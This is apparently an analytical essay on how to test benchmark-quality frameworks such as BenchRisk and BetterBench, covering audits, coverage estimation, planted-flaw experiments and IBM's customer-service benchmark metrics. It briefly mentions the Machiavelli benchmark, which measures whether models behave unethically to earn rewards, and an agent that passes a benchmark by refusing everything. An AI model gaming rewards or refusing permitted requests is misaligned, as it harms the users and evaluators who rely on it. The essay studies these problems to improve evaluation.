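The simplest safeguard is recusal, where people do not rate their own work. Cochrane has this rule, but its authors have not always followed it. In a 2016 study, which Pieper and colleagues summarise, Büchter and Pieper looked at the 18 Cochrane overviews that included a review by one of the overview's own authors. In nine of them, at least one author helped rate a review they had written. A framework team that adopts the rule should therefore publish who rated what, as Pieper and colleagues recommend for overviews.

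Recusal has limits even when everyone complies. A rater may score a colleague's benchmark leniently, and people who recuse themselves from the rating may still have written the criteria. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (2026), on ratings of companies' environmental and social performance, calls for a wider separation between the people who design, implement and evaluate a system, and treats disclosure of conflicts of interest as a separate requirement. BenchRisk's asterisks provide some disclosure, but the same people still hold several of the roles.

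Requiring evidence for each claim would help guard against false or generous answers. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-evaluation as a potential conflict of interest and requires every submission to include supporting files, such as the original scores and settings. An independent evaluator reviews each submission, and as a further check the evaluation is repeated for a 2% sample. The sample includes every submitting organisation at least once per cycle and otherwise concentrates on results close to a failing threshold.

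BenchRisk can't copy this exactly, because rerunning software won't reveal whether a developer has shared the test questions with a paying partner. An auditor could ask to see access records or contracts instead. A small random check can be fairly effective. If ten of a developer's 100 claimed mitigations are false, an auditor who checks ten claims at random has about a 67% chance of finding at least one false one. Checking only two gives about a 19% chance, so a 2% sample would be too small. Since BenchRisk has only 26 benchmarks, an auditor could sample claims from every one.

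Governance frameworks often ask AI companies for documented evaluations, but a developer could submit a genuine but misleading report from a test that silently failed, like those in *Auditing the Audit*. Such documents are more useful for establishing simple facts, such as who has access to the answer key, than for showing that a complicated analysis worked.

A framework can at least mark the claims that nobody has checked. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) scores independent verification as a separate dimension, and concedes that this makes self-reporting bias trackable but does not remove it. BenchRisk could publish one score based on all of a developer's claims and another based only on those that someone had checked. A wide gap between the two would show readers that the first score depended heavily on unchecked claims.

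BetterBench already limits what developers can claim, because its raters use only published material. Outsiders do the scoring, but developers can challenge a score through the website and point out what the raters missed. However, developers get no credit for sensible precautions they keep private, a weakness that McGregor and colleagues want to fix.

None of these safeguards would show whether favouritism affected BenchRisk's published scores. Pieper and colleagues propose a suitable test for medical reviews, in which new raters who do not know the study's purpose score all the reviews again. If the original raters favoured their own reviews, the scores of those reviews should fall, while the others should stay about the same. The comparison with the other reviews matters because the new raters may be stricter overall.

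Outsiders could rescore the three benchmarks that share an author with BenchRisk, along with the five other early ones. Hiding the benchmarks' identities would be difficult, because anyone who knows the field would recognise AILuminate from its documents. But someone could extract the passages that bear on each mitigation, remove the names, and mix passages from all eight benchmarks. The raters would then judge one practice at a time without knowing which benchmark it came from.

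A large fall in only AILuminate's score would suggest that its original raters had been generous or had relied on facts missing from the public documents. The team could tell which by asking AILuminate's developers for evidence on the disputed items. If the score stayed at 74, the ratings would no longer be in doubt, but AILuminate could still lead because nobody had thought to include some failure modes in the list.

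## Tests for missing criteria

Measuring the coverage of BenchRisk's list of failure modes requires a source of defects that did not come from the framework, because neither new raters nor applying BenchRisk to itself would reveal what the list leaves out. That source can be a set of unfamiliar benchmarks, a list that other people compiled, or a taxonomy from another field. With two or more lists, researchers can also use a method from wildlife biology to estimate how many defects appear on none of them.

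### Applying the framework to new benchmarks

McGregor and colleagues tested BenchRisk's coverage as they built it. They broke the production of a benchmark into steps, looked for ways each step could fail, and extended the list with every benchmark they examined. The two MLCommons benchmarks contributed many failure modes over several months, while BBQ mainly led to new mitigations and clearer wording. ARC-AGI brought the count to five because they scored its public and private versions separately. The next three benchmarks produced "far fewer additions", and the team felt confident enough to process the remaining 18 in parallel.

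They give no counts, so "far fewer" could mean a drop from twenty additions to ten or from twenty to one. Every benchmark led the team to add a failure mode or a mitigation, except three for which it deliberately stopped extending the list. Fifteen of the last 18 benchmarks led to additions, so a 27th probably would too.

The number of new failure modes found per benchmark falls when the list is nearly complete, but it can also fall when the benchmarks examined are similar. Suppose benchmarks can fail in 80 ways, of which 60 can affect any text benchmark and 20 can affect only benchmarks that use a simulator. A team examines text benchmarks one at a time, and each reveals 30% of the text failures still missing from the list. The first benchmark adds 18 failure modes, the fifth about four, and the eighth only one or two. The list would then contain about 57 of the 80 failure modes and none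 of the 20 that involve simulators, though the team could reasonably conclude that it was almost finished.

The count can also fall because people put less effort into searching. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they spent more time generating the initial list, and a team scoring 18 benchmarks in parallel has less time to consider what is peculiar to each. To separate these explanations, they would need to record the hours spent on each benchmark along with the additions.

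Something close to the invented example happened when McGregor and colleagues tested the limits of their list on benchmarks that use simulators, which are programs that stand in for a game or another environment during the test. One of these benchmarks was Machiavelli, which measures whether a model behaves unethically to earn rewards. They found that their general definitions still worked, but they also found so many new failure modes, such as a badly calibrated simulator, that they ruled them out of scope and left them for later work.

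That was a sensible way to finish a paper, but it was also the project's most demanding test of coverage, and the list failed it. The three benchmarks remain in the results table with their names struck through. Machiavelli's mean score of 31 therefore leaves out problems the team already knew about. The gap matters more for newer benchmarks because many tests of AI agents now use simulated customers, websites or computers.

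ARC-AGI exposed a smaller gap in BenchRisk's list, which did not yet cover overfitting (systems becoming tuned to one test) through repeated but limited runs. The ARC competitions allowed about 10,000 such runs. The benchmark's makers noticed that the systems of 2020 had together already solved 49% of the puzzles, while the top three scores in 2024 averaged 44.5%. The later winners might therefore have been solving much the same puzzles as the earlier systems.

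McGregor and colleagues learned of the problem because ARC's makers had diagnosed and published it. A team working from developers' documents will find the faults that developers noticed and chose to describe. If no one at ARC had compared the 2020 and 2024 results, ARC's documents would probably have added nothing to the list, and the count of additions would have looked more reassuring.

### Comparing the list with other lists

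Between examining BBQ and ARC-AGI, McGregor and colleagues reviewed BetterBench's questions and coded each one as relevant to reliability (whether a user should trust the benchmark for a decision), scientific replication, or both. They found five new failure modes, all related to design, and 19 practices that BenchRisk did not yet list as mitigations.

The 19 practices make up more than 40% of BetterBench's criteria, a large share to be missing from BenchRisk's list after months of work on three benchmarks. But the comparison came early, so it measures how incomplete the list was at that point. The team has not reported a similar comparison for the finished list of 57 failure modes.

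A criterion that appears on only one of two lists may have been left out of the other deliberately. Reuel and colleagues, for example, chose not to include whether a benchmark can reliably detect an improvement of 1%, or whether its developers label small corrections, such as removing a faulty question, as a new version. Counting these omissions as oversights would underrate the care that went into BetterBench, but its scores still don't help a user who needs to detect small improvements.

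*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger review, offers a second list. It covers 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. The researchers began with 46,114 articles, narrowed them to 2,189 by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and screened those with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then made the final selection and answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark.

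McGregor and colleagues developed BenchRisk mostly by working up from individual benchmarks, while Bean and colleagues drew their questions from the literature on construct validity, much of which began in psychological testing. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which contain 27 checklist items. McGregor and colleagues give eight specific failure modes as examples, and the table matches each with the closest checklist item.

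| BenchRisk failure mode | Closest checklist item in Bean and colleagues | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 2: The task is too broad to cover reasonably | State the scope and any aspects left out | Close |
| 3: Prompt writers use language models | Verify the quality of automatically generated items | Partial |
| 15: Known properties of the prompts allow unrealistic scores | Keep some test items back | Partial |
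| 25: Developers build the evaluator into their product | None | None |
| 31: The evaluator performs poorly for all models | Validate any automated reading of answers | Partial |
| 36: Scores appear without uncertainty | Report uncertainty for all main scores | Close |
| 38: Users misunderstand the charts | None | None |
| 46: Developers can run the benchmark without limit | Keep some test items back, because repeated use leads to overfitting | Close |

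In the partial matches, the two teams address the same topic but have different concerns. For example, Bean and colleagues worry that prompts written by language models may be poor or unrepresentative questions, while McGregor and colleagues worry that such prompts may give some models an unfair advantage. The two unmatched failure modes involve a company that games the test and a reader who misunderstands the results. Both fit BenchRisk's focus on people who rely on benchmarks for decisions, whereas Bean and colleagues write mainly for researchers who build benchmarks.

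The comparison also explains the ARC problem. Bean and colleagues describe how a field that keeps trying to improve on one benchmark gradually selects methods that suit that benchmark, even if nobody cheats. Limiting each developer's runs doesn't prevent this, because the selection happens across the whole field.

In the other direction, Bean and colleagues report several common problems that none of these eight failure modes covers:

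- Convenience sampling, or using whatever questions are easy to obtain. Developers of 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on it entirely, and another 27.0% did so in part. Questions from an exam that bans calculators, for instance, have numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so they are a poor guide to how a model handles larger ones.
- Reuse of old material. In 42.6% of cases, developers took at least some data from existing benchmarks, which may bring over old flaws and questions that models have already seen.
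- Confounding abilities. A benchmark may require a strict answer format, as 21.1% do, and so mark a model wrong when it solved the problem but formatted the answer badly.
- Undivided concepts. Many benchmarks test an ability made up of several others. Bean and colleagues point out that GSM8K mixes reading comprehension with logical reasoning, and recommend measuring how much each contributes.

BenchRisk's other 49 failure modes may cover some or all of these. The eight are the team's illustrations, so they can't show what share of the whole list would match. For a proper comparison, two people would independently look for a counterpart to each of the 27 items among all 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, then publish the items for which they found none.

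Even that would not be a fully independent check. Bean and colleagues cite BetterBench as a source of best practices, and all three teams build on the 2021 definition of a benchmark by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. If this literature has overlooked a kind of defect, every list could omit it.

### The catch-all failure mode

Many of BetterBench's practices, such as thorough documentation, help peer reviewers. McGregor and colleagues counted many of these practices as mitigating BenchRisk's catch-all failure mode for overlooked problems. They compare peer review to red teaming, in which people deliberately search for weaknesses.

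The catch-all makes coverage hard to measure. Any defect a critic discovers, including the simulator problems, arguably falls under it already, so BenchRisk would have perfect coverage by definition. A coverage test should therefore exclude the catch-all and count a defect as covered only if a more specific item would have led a rater to it.

The 445 benchmarks provide some evidence about how well peer review protects against overlooked problems. All appeared in the proceedings of selective conferences, yet nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers had accepted hundreds of benchmarks without a safeguard that textbooks recommend, which makes it doubtful that they reliably spot problems no checklist mentions. However, Bean and colleagues didn't examine unreviewed benchmarks,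 and reviewers may have caught many other faults before publication.

Peer review could contribute more to BenchRisk's coverage of failure modes. Many machine-learning conferences publish their reviews, so the team or anyone else could collect the criticisms of benchmark papers, remove those that match an existing failure mode, and submit the rest as candidates through BenchRisk's public procedure.

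### Estimating what every list misses

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second sample. If a fifth of the second sample carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. This is the capture-recapture method, and its simplest formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of animals in both, and N is the estimated population.

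Software engineers apply capture-recapture to documents and code. Each inspector searches for defects alone, and a defect that two inspectors both find counts as recaptured. Basin proposed the idea for two software testers in 1973. Eick and colleagues introduced it to inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). A project manager can use the estimated number of remaining defects to decide whether a document needs another inspection.

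The same arithmetic works for lists of failure modes. Suppose one team lists 40, another lists 25, and 20 appear on both. The first list contains 20 of the second team's 25, or 80%. If it contains the same share of all failure modes, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, which matches the formula. Together the two lists contain 40 + 25 − 20 = 45, so about five are missing from both. The estimated coverage is 80% for the first list, 50% for the second and 90% for the two combined.

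The estimate doesn't identify the five missing criteria. It also depends on how the teams divide their criteria into entries. One list may have a single entry for leaked test questions, where the other has separate entries for accidental leaks, deliberate training on the test and leaks through paraphrase. The estimate rises to 62.5 if a strict judge finds only 16 matches between the lists, and falls to about 42 if a lenient judge finds 24.

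A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every failure mode is equally easy to think of. In an invented case, there are 100 failure modes, of which 30 are famous and 70 are obscure. Each team lists 90% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones, so each list has 27 + 7 = 34 entries. The teams can expect to share about 25 entries, nearly all of them famous. The formula then gives 34 × 34 ÷ 25, or about 46 failure modes in total. The teams know of 43 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed three, when they had missed 57.

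Tests on real documents confirm that estimates tend to be too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections of software requirements by professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight inspectors read each document, which contained 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible group of a given size from these inspectors, calculated an estimate for each group, and compared it with the true number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low.

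Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. It uses the number of defects that only one inspector found, because a high number suggests that more remain. The simplest form multiplies this number by (k − 1) ÷ k, where k is the number of inspectors, and adds the result to the number of known defects. If five lists contain 60 different failure modes and 15 of those appear on just one list, the estimated total is 60 + 15 × 4/5 = 72. Two lists are too few for either version to be trustworthy, so even the clean example of 40 and 25 shows little more than that some failure modes are probably missing.

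### Lists that borrow from each other

Capture-recapture also requires the lists to be independent. Briand and colleagues explain that inspectors who collaborate find more defects in common, while those who specialise in different kinds of defects have fewer in common. Collaboration therefore makes the estimate too low, and specialisation makes it too high.

Borrowing has the same effect as collaboration. Suppose the team with 40 failure modes copies the five it lacks from the other team's list. Its list now has 45 entries, including all 25 of the other team's. The formula gives 45 × 25 ÷ 25 = 45, which is the number already known. The estimated number of missing failure modes has dropped from five to zero, although nobody has discovered a new one.

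BenchRisk and BetterBench are close to this situation. McGregor and colleagues coded all of BetterBench's questions and adopted new items from them for BenchRisk, so much of the overlap between the finished lists is by design. If they adopted everything relevant to reliability, the formula would return the length of BenchRisk's own list, however many failure modes both teams had missed. Reuel worked on both projects, which may have added to the overlap. The frameworks also have different purposes, which McGregor and colleagues give as the reason the two sets of scores don't correlate. Different purposes would normally reduce the overlap, but not for items that one team copied from the other.

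A better comparison would use BenchRisk's list from just before the team read BetterBench. The five new failure modes would then correctly count as missing from BenchRisk. The shared author and the use of only two lists would still be problems.

Lists made for this purpose would be more useful. A research group could recruit five or more people who know about evaluation but haven't read any of these frameworks, give them the same benchmarks, and ask each to list every way the results could mislead a user. They would work alone, as software inspectors do before their meeting. Two other people would merge the entries, as in the NASA data, so that a problem described in different words counts once. Comparing the merged list with BenchRisk's would show which problems BenchRisk omits, and the jackknife would give a rough minimum for how many problems remain unlisted.

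### Taxonomies from other fields

People who work on AI evaluation read many of the same papers, so even lists of criteria they write separately may omit the same things. An existing classification from another field is less likely to have the same gaps.

In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) uses this approach to find gaps in what benchmarks test. He sorted 452 public benchmarks into 41 work activities from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. He then linked the activities to 38 areas of banking from an industry standard. Only 24 of the 41 activities had any benchmark. The other 17 were physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, coaching colleagues and resolving conflicts.

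Grouping the same 452 benchmarks by topic would not have produced a category for resolving conflicts, because no benchmark would have belonged in it. The gap became visible because the category existed beforehand and Hudson kept it when it turned out to be empty. Not every empty category calls for a new benchmark. A bank choosing a chatbot can ignore the lack of a test for handling and moving objects, but it may care a great deal about negotiation.

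Full categories need more scrutiny than empty ones. Hudson assigns 21 benchmarks to "Assisting and Caring for Others". They include HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, but also a machine-translation benchmark and WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A reader who saw only the number 21 would think benchmarks covered this activity fairly well. Hudson calls the assignments a candidate mapping and "not a validated ground truth", and says they rest on the maintainer's judgement. Because the categories come from public standards, other people can repeat the sorting and see where they disagree.

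Hudson's taxonomy covers kinds of work, so it can't reveal missing criteria in a framework such as BenchRisk. Finding those requires a classification of the ways a measurement can go wrong. Psychological testing provides one with its types of validity, and Bean and colleagues used several of these for their questions. Predictive validity, for example, concerns whether a score predicts later performance. A team could sort BenchRisk's 57 failure modes by type of validity and examine any type with few or none.

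A test for missing criteria would also need classifications other than psychologists' types of validity. Psychologists developed those for human test-takers, whereas AI models are trained on a large part of the internet and replaced by new versions every few months. A framework could have a criterion for every type of validity and still lack one for a model that was trained on the test questions, or for a company that releases a new model under the old name.

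## Experiments with deliberately damaged benchmarks

A framework can list a kind of defect and still give a high score to a benchmark that has it, because the raters miss the defect or the formula gives it little weight. Researchers can test for this by deliberately damaging a benchmark and checking whether the damaged version scores lower than the original. Replacing a third of the correct answers with wrong ones, for example, is certain to make the benchmark worse, so researchers can run the test without knowing how good the original was.

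A fall in a damaged benchmark's score means little if harmless changes would also lower the score. The experiment should therefore include some harmless changes, such as rewording an instruction without altering its meaning. These should leave the score about the same.

The researchers also have to check that the damage reached the scorer. In the self-audit in *Auditing the Audit*, one alteration changed the labels on multiple-choice answers. The auditors checked one part of their software and found that the alteration left the prompt unchanged in only 0.2% of cases for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 1.8% for BBQ. But a different part of the software built the prompts for the scorer in use, and it didn't use the new labels, so the alteration left 100% of those prompts unchanged.

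### The IBM Research experiment

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) tested metrics for benchmarks of customer-service agents. In these benchmarks, a language model plays a customer, and the agent under test has to handle the request while following the company's policy. Each task specifies what the customer wants, how the agent is expected to behave, and what the company's database contains at the start.

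The team at IBM Research defined four metrics, all of which use a language model as the judge.

| Metric | What the judge compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Description alignment | Expected behaviour with the customer's request | 1 to 10 |
| Policy alignment | Expected behaviour with the company's policy | 1 to 10 |
| Violations per task | The customer's request with the policy | Average number of policy rules that a request breaks |
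| Violation coverage | The customer's request with the policy | Share of policy rules that at least three tasks break |

High scores on the two violation metrics are considered good. For example, if a policy forbids changing the number of passengers on a booking, a customer's request to remove a passenger tests whether the agent will refuse.

Koren and colleagues then needed benchmarks of known relative quality, so they used an existing pipeline, IntellAgent, to generate five for an airline and five for a retailer, with 975 tasks in all. Within each domain, a different language model extracted the policies and wrote the tasks for each benchmark. GPT-4o carried out the final stages for all ten because the weaker models could not complete them reliably. The team sorted the benchmarks into three tiers by the strength of the model that wrote the tasks: GPT-5.4 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet in the top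 tier, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B in the middle, and Llama-3.2-1B at the bottom.

A good metric should score every benchmark above those in lower tiers, which gives eight comparisons per domain. The ordering score is the share of these comparisons that come out as expected. With GPT-5.4, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-2-Flash as judges, all four metrics scored 1.0 in the airline domain. In retail, the average was 0.92. Violations per task still scored 1.0 with every judge, while description alignment averaged 0.83.

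Only 4 of the 120 possible orders of a domain's five benchmarks satisfy all eight comparisons, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a perfect result. However, the twelve perfect airline results (four metrics, each with three judges) all concern the same five benchmarks, so they are not independent.

### Do stronger models write better benchmarks?

The ordering score relies on the assumption that they do. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six language models write test questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts, and a panel of ten models answer them. A model's skill at writing questions correlated only weakly (about 0.37) with its skill at answering them. Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench*, an informal experiment with the same name, asked models to invent tests that were solvable but hard for their rivals.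 Gemini 3.5 Flash did better at this than Claude Opus 4.6, although it was worse at solving the others' tests.

These results don't refute the assumption as Koren and colleagues use it. Zheng and colleagues compared a handful of fairly capable models, and a relationship that is weak among similar models can still be strong across a wider range. Llama-3.2-1B is tiny, and it would be surprising if it wrote tasks as well as GPT-5.4. Using three tiers also means the IBM team doesn't have to say which of the two top models writes better benchmarks. But such large gaps make the test easy, and someone choosing between two professionally made benchmarks needs a metric that can detect much smaller differences.

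Benchmarks that differ greatly in quality also differ in other ways. The stronger models wrote expected behaviours that covered the whole procedure, including what information to collect and when to ask for confirmation, so ranking the benchmarks by word count might have produced much the same order. Koren and colleagues could check this by calculating the ordering score for length alone.

GPT-5.4 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet were both generators and judges, so they may have favoured their own benchmarks. Gemini-2-Flash generated none of the benchmarks, but it also ranked the airline ones in perfect order, and it averaged 0.88 for retail, where the other two judges each averaged 0.94. Self-preference therefore can't explain most of the result. The small difference between the judges could be due to self-preference or to Gemini-2-Flash being a less capable judge. All three might also favour the polished,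 detailed prose that strong models produce, and adding more judges of the same kind would not reveal this bias.

### What the damage adds

The damage experiments do not rely on the assumption about generators, because they compare each benchmark with a damaged copy of itself. In one experiment, Koren and colleagues moved expected behaviours to the wrong tasks in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each benchmark. Description alignment fell at every step, in both domains and for all five generators. In the other, they judged airline tasks by the retail policy and retail tasks by the airline policy. Policy alignment, violations per task and violation coverage all fell substantially.

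The steady decline in the swapping experiment is closer to one successful test than four, because a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. If intact tasks average 8 and swapped ones average 2, the benchmark must score about 6.8 after 20% damage, 5.6 after 40%, 4.4 after 60% and 3.2 after 80%. The experiment shows only that the judge gives mismatched pairs lower scores than matched ones.

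Koren and colleagues chose both the metrics and the damage, and they tested each metric only on damage to something its judge compares. A metric that measures whether the expected behaviour fits the request should fall when that behaviour is replaced with one from a different request. But the judge for the two violation metrics is not shown the expected behaviours, so swapping 80% of them would leave a benchmark's violation scores unchanged, apart from random variation in the judge. Anyone who chose a benchmark by those two metrics could end up with one whose expected behaviours are mostly wrong.

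Both kinds of damage are also crude. A subtler test would change a refund period from "five to seven business days" to "two to three" and nothing else. The paper offers some evidence on faults of this size from the team's reading of airline tasks with low policy alignment. In one task, the expected behaviour has the agent offer travel insurance to a customer who has already booked, which the policy forbids, and the judge flagged this. In another, the judge flagged details missing from the customer's description, even though this metric concerns the policy. These examples show that some low scores were deserved and that at least one was based partly on the wrong criterion. They can't show how many faulty tasks received high scores, because the team read only tasks with low ones.

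All of these damage experiments used Gemini-2-Flash as the only judge, and of the three judges it agreed least with a human annotator.

### Agreement with a target that shares the score's inputs

The annotator rated 50 tasks on the three metrics that apply to single tasks. Koren and colleagues compared these ratings with the judges' scores using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two raters put a pair of tasks in the same order. The nine correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.67. Ignoring ties, this means the annotator and a judge agreed on the order of 66% of pairs at the lowest correlation and 84% at the highest. Guessing would give 50%.

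The paper describes this as independent validation, but according to its appendix the annotator was one of the authors and used the same criteria as the judges' prompts. The correlations therefore measure how similarly a model and an author apply the criteria, not whether the criteria pick out good tasks. The sample also mixes all five generators, so some of the agreement may come from the judges and the annotator both giving low scores to the smallest model's poor tasks.

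Koren and colleagues could have used the annotator's ratings to test the assumption about generators more directly. They argue that the correlations support it, but they don't report the annotator's average rating for each generator. If the annotator had rated the top tier's tasks highest without knowing which model wrote each one, that would be better evidence than a correlation across the whole sample.

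Sharing criteria is a mild form of a more general problem. Agreement becomes inflated whenever the target for validating a score includes something that went into the score. Suppose a framework's score S comes from a set of visible checks. Its authors validate S against "overall quality", which they define as a weighted average of S and the result H of some hidden checks, with weight w on S. If S and H vary equally but have nothing to do with each other, the correlation between the score and overall quality is:

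r = w ÷ √(w² + (1 − w)²)

The correlation r is 0.71 with equal weights and 0.97 with 80% of the weight on the visible checks. Yet S is useless for predicting the hidden checks, because its correlation with H alone is zero. The remedy is to report that correlation. Zheng and colleagues take this precaution when they measure how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, comparing the results on each question with a total that leaves that question out.

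Overlap between development and validation data can be hard to see. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an audio project in which each row of data held a pair of performances. No pair appeared in both the training data and the test data, but a single performance could appear in both as part of different pairs. A framework team would make the same mistake if it refined its criteria on one damaged copy of the BBQ benchmark and then validated them on another. The second copy would contain a new flaw, but the raters would already know the benchmark, and the team would already have adjusted the criteria to suit it.

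People who run customer-service systems and have not seen the criteria could rank the same 50 tasks by how useful each would be for testing an agent. Their ranking would be a more independent target for the IBM metrics.

### A curated benchmark with low scores

Koren and colleagues also scored the 50 human-written airline tasks in τ³-bench. Its maintainers released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrected sets of tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. The airline tasks nevertheless scored in roughly the same range as the benchmarks from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B.

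| Metric | Claude-4.5-Sonnet as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Description alignment | 3.50 | 4.54 |
| Policy alignment | 5.28 | 3.80 |
| Violations per task | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Violation coverage | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Either τ³-bench, which is carefully maintained, is about as bad as a benchmark produced by a very small model, or the metrics don't work well on benchmarks written in a different style. Koren and colleagues favour the second explanation for the two alignment metrics. The expected behaviour in τ³-bench usually gives only the outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation. Policy alignment penalises missing steps, so a short entry gets a low score even when it is correct.

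This is convincing, though limited, and the way τ-bench works supports it. The original version grades an agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with a target state. Koren and colleagues used the benchmark's written assertions as the expected behaviour, so their judges apparently did not see the target state. The judges may have marked down the assertions for omitting information that the target state contains.

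But the explanation weakens the earlier results. If the alignment metrics give higher scores to detail regardless of correctness, detail could have put the synthetic benchmarks in the expected order, since the stronger models wrote more of it. Someone could settle this by expanding the τ³-bench entries into full procedures, without changing any outcome, and cutting the GPT-5.4 entries down to their outcomes. If the order of their scores reversed, the metrics would be measuring style.

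The violation scores need a different explanation, because their judge doesn't read the expected behaviour. The strongest generators produced 1.5 to 2.3 violations per task, several times as many as in τ³-bench. Koren and colleagues take this as a real difference in difficulty, and some of it probably is. But they also had to give the judge different information. It saw the relevant database records for the synthetic benchmarks, but only the customer's description for τ³-bench. If only the database shows that a ticket is non-refundable, a judge without access to it will miss that a refund request breaks the rules.

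Violation coverage also depends on the number of tasks in a benchmark, because a rule counts only when at least three tasks break it. If each task had a 4% chance of breaking a particular rule, that rule would reach the threshold 77% of the time in a benchmark of 100 tasks, like the synthetic airline ones, but only 32% of the time in a benchmark of 50, like τ³-bench, even though the tasks are no different.

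It's also unclear whether more violations make a better benchmark. Koren and colleagues agree that a good benchmark needs requests the agent should fulfil, but they leave such requests out of the violation metrics because nearly every benchmark would score well on them. A benchmark containing only forbidden requests could therefore get the best violation scores, and an agent that refused everything might pass it. Real customers mostly ask for things they are allowed to have, so the lower figure for τ³-bench may be closer to ordinary customer service.

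### Planting flaws for human raters

BetterBench and BenchRisk depend on people who read documents, so an experiment with deliberately damaged benchmarks would test the readers as well as the criteria. Medical journals have run similar experiments on peer reviewers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a 2008 study by Schroter and colleagues in which the *BMJ* sent 607 reviewers three reports of clinical trials with the authors' names removed and nine major errors added. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, adds that there were five minor errors too, and that the average reviewer found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major ones, depending on the paper, or about 30%.

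Reviewers may be no better at finding faults that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Training reviewers may not help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the margin of error was wide.

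Framework raters have some advantages over these reviewers, since they work through specific questions and at least two people rate each benchmark. If two raters each independently find 30% of the flaws, together they find 51%. The real figure would be lower, because a flaw that is hard for one rater to spot is usually hard for the other. So it would be unwise to assume that raters catch most of the flaws their criteria cover.

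A blinded experiment could measure this. People who had not worked on the framework would choose 15 little-known benchmarks and plant two flaws in a copy of each. They would also make harmless edits to some of the intact copies, so that raters could not identify the damaged ones by signs of editing. Before the rating began, they would deposit a list of the flaws so that nobody could later remove inconvenient ones from it. Each rater would score one version of every benchmark without knowing which versions contained flaws.

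The outsiders could model the flaws they introduce on ones from real benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated auditor that found tasks with hidden dependencies on their software environment, gaps in their instructions, and grading code that was too limited. These are all less obvious than a retail policy attached to an airline task.

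For some flaws, BenchRisk's formula predicts how far the score should fall. If the outsiders delete a benchmark's restriction on on-demand evaluation, its score should fall by 0.56 points, provided that no other mitigation limits repeated runs. A smaller drop would mean that some raters had given credit for a restriction that was no longer there. Raters who read only the documentation have no reason to notice a wrong answer key, so BetterBench's score would probably not change, which matters to people who use the score to choose a benchmark.

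After scoring, the raters would list every problem they had noticed, whether or not a criterion covered it. If they noticed a flaw but the score didn't fall, the framework has no criterion for it or gives it too little weight. If they missed a flaw that a criterion covers, the wording or the rating procedure needs work. If ten of 30 planted flaws lowered the score, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 19% to 51%. That is rough, but precise enough to distinguish a framework that detects a third of planted flaws from one that detects most of them.

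The framework's developers might object that some flaws are outside its scope. BetterBench's developers, for example, could object if the outsiders made a benchmark measure the wrong thing. A third party could sort the flaws by the framework's published scope before the rating starts, and report the results for the two groups separately.

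## Comparison with other frameworks and other weights

If two frameworks both measure the quality of benchmarks, they should give the same benchmarks similar scores. McGregor and colleagues compared BenchRisk with BetterBench and found no significant relation between their scores. They had expected this for longevity and usability, because BetterBench gives higher scores when developers make their test data accessible, and BenchRisk when they keep it private. But the scores looked unrelated on the other dimensions too.

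GPQA and MMLU illustrate the mismatch. On BetterBench's 15-point scale, GPQA scores 11.0 and MMLU 5.5, but their BenchRisk means are 43 for GPQA and 40 for MMLU. The BenchRisk means are close because larger differences on individual dimensions mostly cancel out. GPQA leads by 34 points on correctness and 21 on intelligibility, while MMLU leads by 26 on consistency and by less on comprehensiveness and longevity.

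McGregor and colleagues attribute the result to the frameworks measuring different things. They say BetterBench does not account for companies that try to game a test, users who fail to read the documentation, or safety-critical use in many settings. This explanation covers every dimension except consistency, which should matter as much to a researcher as to a buyer. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the aims of researchers and decision-makers diverge on longevity but align on the other four dimensions. If so, the two frameworks should agree at least a little on those four.

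### A sample too small to show independence

McGregor and colleagues report neither the correlations nor the number of benchmarks behind them. That number can't exceed 24, BetterBench's total. A correlation between n pairs of scores is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is larger than

r = t ÷ √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the cut-off from Student's t distribution, about 2.18 for 14 pairs. The table also gives the approximate chance of a significant result if the true correlation is 0.5.

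| Benchmarks scored by both | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 30% |
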